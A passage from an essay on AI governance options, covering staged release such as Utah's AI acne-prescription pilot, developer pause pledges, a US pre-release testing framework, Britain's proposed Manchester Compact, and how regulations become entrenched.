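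The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he begins by asking whether AI is normal, and argues that its abilities can surprise even its developers, which justifies extraordinary restrictions on what they sell. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such restrictions tend to grow. They cite the American government's attempt to control encryption software by limiting exports and investigating a programmer for releasing his work. Courts and later administrations removed these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows that a government can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI model can carry out a crime, not just hide one as encryption can.

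Investing in resilience would waste little even if AI attacks never came, since a hospital, for example, would still benefit from better computer security. Leaving models unrestricted could do far more harm if that decision proved wrong. People would probably notice a wave of cyberattacks within days and could repair most of the damage, but they could not reverse a pandemic. Resilience also requires many agencies to plan, spend and cooperate, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit the American government does badly. If the government leaves models unrestricted but never builds the defences, it will have adopted Thierer's policy without intending to.

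### Releasing AI in stages

Utah is trying staged release on a small scale. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
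2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The system can prescribe only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so a wrong prescription should do limited harm, and patients can stop the treatment. The design is very good by Collingridge's criteria, because doctors will catch common errors early and the state can end the pilot without leaving anyone untreated.

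The thresholds are less useful for rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the first 100 patients have only a 10% chance of including a case, and the first 500 have a 39% chance. Even if doctors find no serious error among 500 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 1,000. That is a good reason to keep checking samples, and to repeat the early stages before adding stronger drugs to the list.

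A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the short list. Developers have instead promised to act when a model's abilities reach certain levels. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes several of these promises. Meta said it would "stop development" of a system it could not make safe, OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic said it would pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards.

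Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, so the senator's office is too harsh when it complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. The complaint is fairer about stopping, which no leading developer has done. A company has an obvious reason to interpret a test result generously if it sets the trigger, runs the test itself and loses money when the trigger is met. Casar told reporters that no other industry works this way.

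Winter and Bullock suggest writing such triggers into law, so that a rule takes effect only once a specified condition is met. This would let a government agree on its response before a valuable product is at stake. But someone still has to choose the right condition. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one in which they argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. If so, a trigger based on a model's abilities might restrict the model long before or long after it affected society.

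Stages also have to begin before release. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, before some of the models had any ordinary users, so stages that started at release would not have covered them. A developer that publishes a model's weights goes straight to the last stage.

### The American framework and the Manchester Compact

The American government has adopted a loose form of staged release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Conner explains that the order does not require licensing, but that Anthropic's forced withdrawal of its models the same month has made the system work much like licensing.

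A month is long enough to find some software flaws and warn the people who need to fix them. Before the order came out, Narayanan and Kapoor said that voluntary testing of this kind was a fairly mild measure that could give defenders useful time. But a month is too short for harms that develop slowly, and perhaps for some that don't, since Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own incidents.

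The framework's secrecy is a bigger weakness. In November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Collingridge wanted rival experts to look for mistakes publicly, but without this information outside experts cannot tell whether officials are testing for the wrong dangers or treating companies unequally. A later president could cancel the framework in a day, but few people would know whether it should be cancelled.

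Britain's proposal is closer to preparation. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Governments would agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

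The best precedent for the compact is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which also began with cooperation and no limits. Governments added binding limits two years later, but by then scientists had reported the ozone hole, and negotiators had a few identifiable chemicals to restrict. Governments can easily sign a principle that humans must keep control because they can disagree about what it forbids. If Britain also waits for other countries to agree before passing its own law, slow negotiations could delay that law.

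### Rules that become hard to change

AI laws can become entrenched much as technologies do. Companies buy equipment and hire staff to comply, and those that have already paid may oppose a change that helps new competitors. Legislatures are also slow. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

The AI safety bill that California's Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Even allowing for the cost of earlier research, a threshold that looked sensible in the summer of 2024 would have been doubtful by January 2025, and changing it would have required a new law.

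Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. This worked well for the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which the National Institutes of Health relaxed as evidence of safety accumulated. However, voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures. An early draft of the California bill allowed easier updates, and Winter and Bullock think lawmakers added the fixed sum to reassure small companies that they would stay exempt.

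Making a rule easy to correct also makes it easy to abandon. Officials dropped the Biden administration's reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, although AI companies had not objected to the basic idea. An expiry date would not solve this, because opponents could let a useful rule lapse. Requiring a public review of the evidence before anyone strengthens or removes a rule might help more.

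Governments can also entrench the absence of rules. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Supporters wanted to spare companies from conflicting state laws. But if the ban had proved mistaken, Congress would have had to pass another law to undo it, and states could have gathered little evidence in the meantime about which rules work.

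### Evidence that would favour each policy

The choice between these policies depends partly on facts that researchers can investigate.

| Policy | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare to regulate | Warnings come well before serious harm, and officials act on them | Officials receive clear warnings and do nothing, or have only weeks to respond |
| Ban or pause | Developers still cannot control their strongest models, and rivals accept inspections | Developers learn to control those models, or rivals continue in secret |
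| Allow use and build resilience | Defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them | A single attack does damage that nobody can repair |
| Release in stages | Small trials reveal most of the faults that appear in wide use | Serious faults appear mainly after the last stage |

How fast AI improves itself matters to all four policies. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Kapoor and colleagues have tested whether AI agents can also do open-ended AI research, where there is no simple way to check the answer. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced.

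These findings are compatible, because AI could speed up the routine parts of research while people still choose the questions and judge the results. The tests by Kapoor and colleagues do not measure what the companies' stronger, unreleased models can do, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the normal-technology view correct unless a sudden break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. If agents begin to pass Kapoor and colleagues' tests, the case for relying on slow adoption will weaken, and unprepared governments will have less time to prepare.
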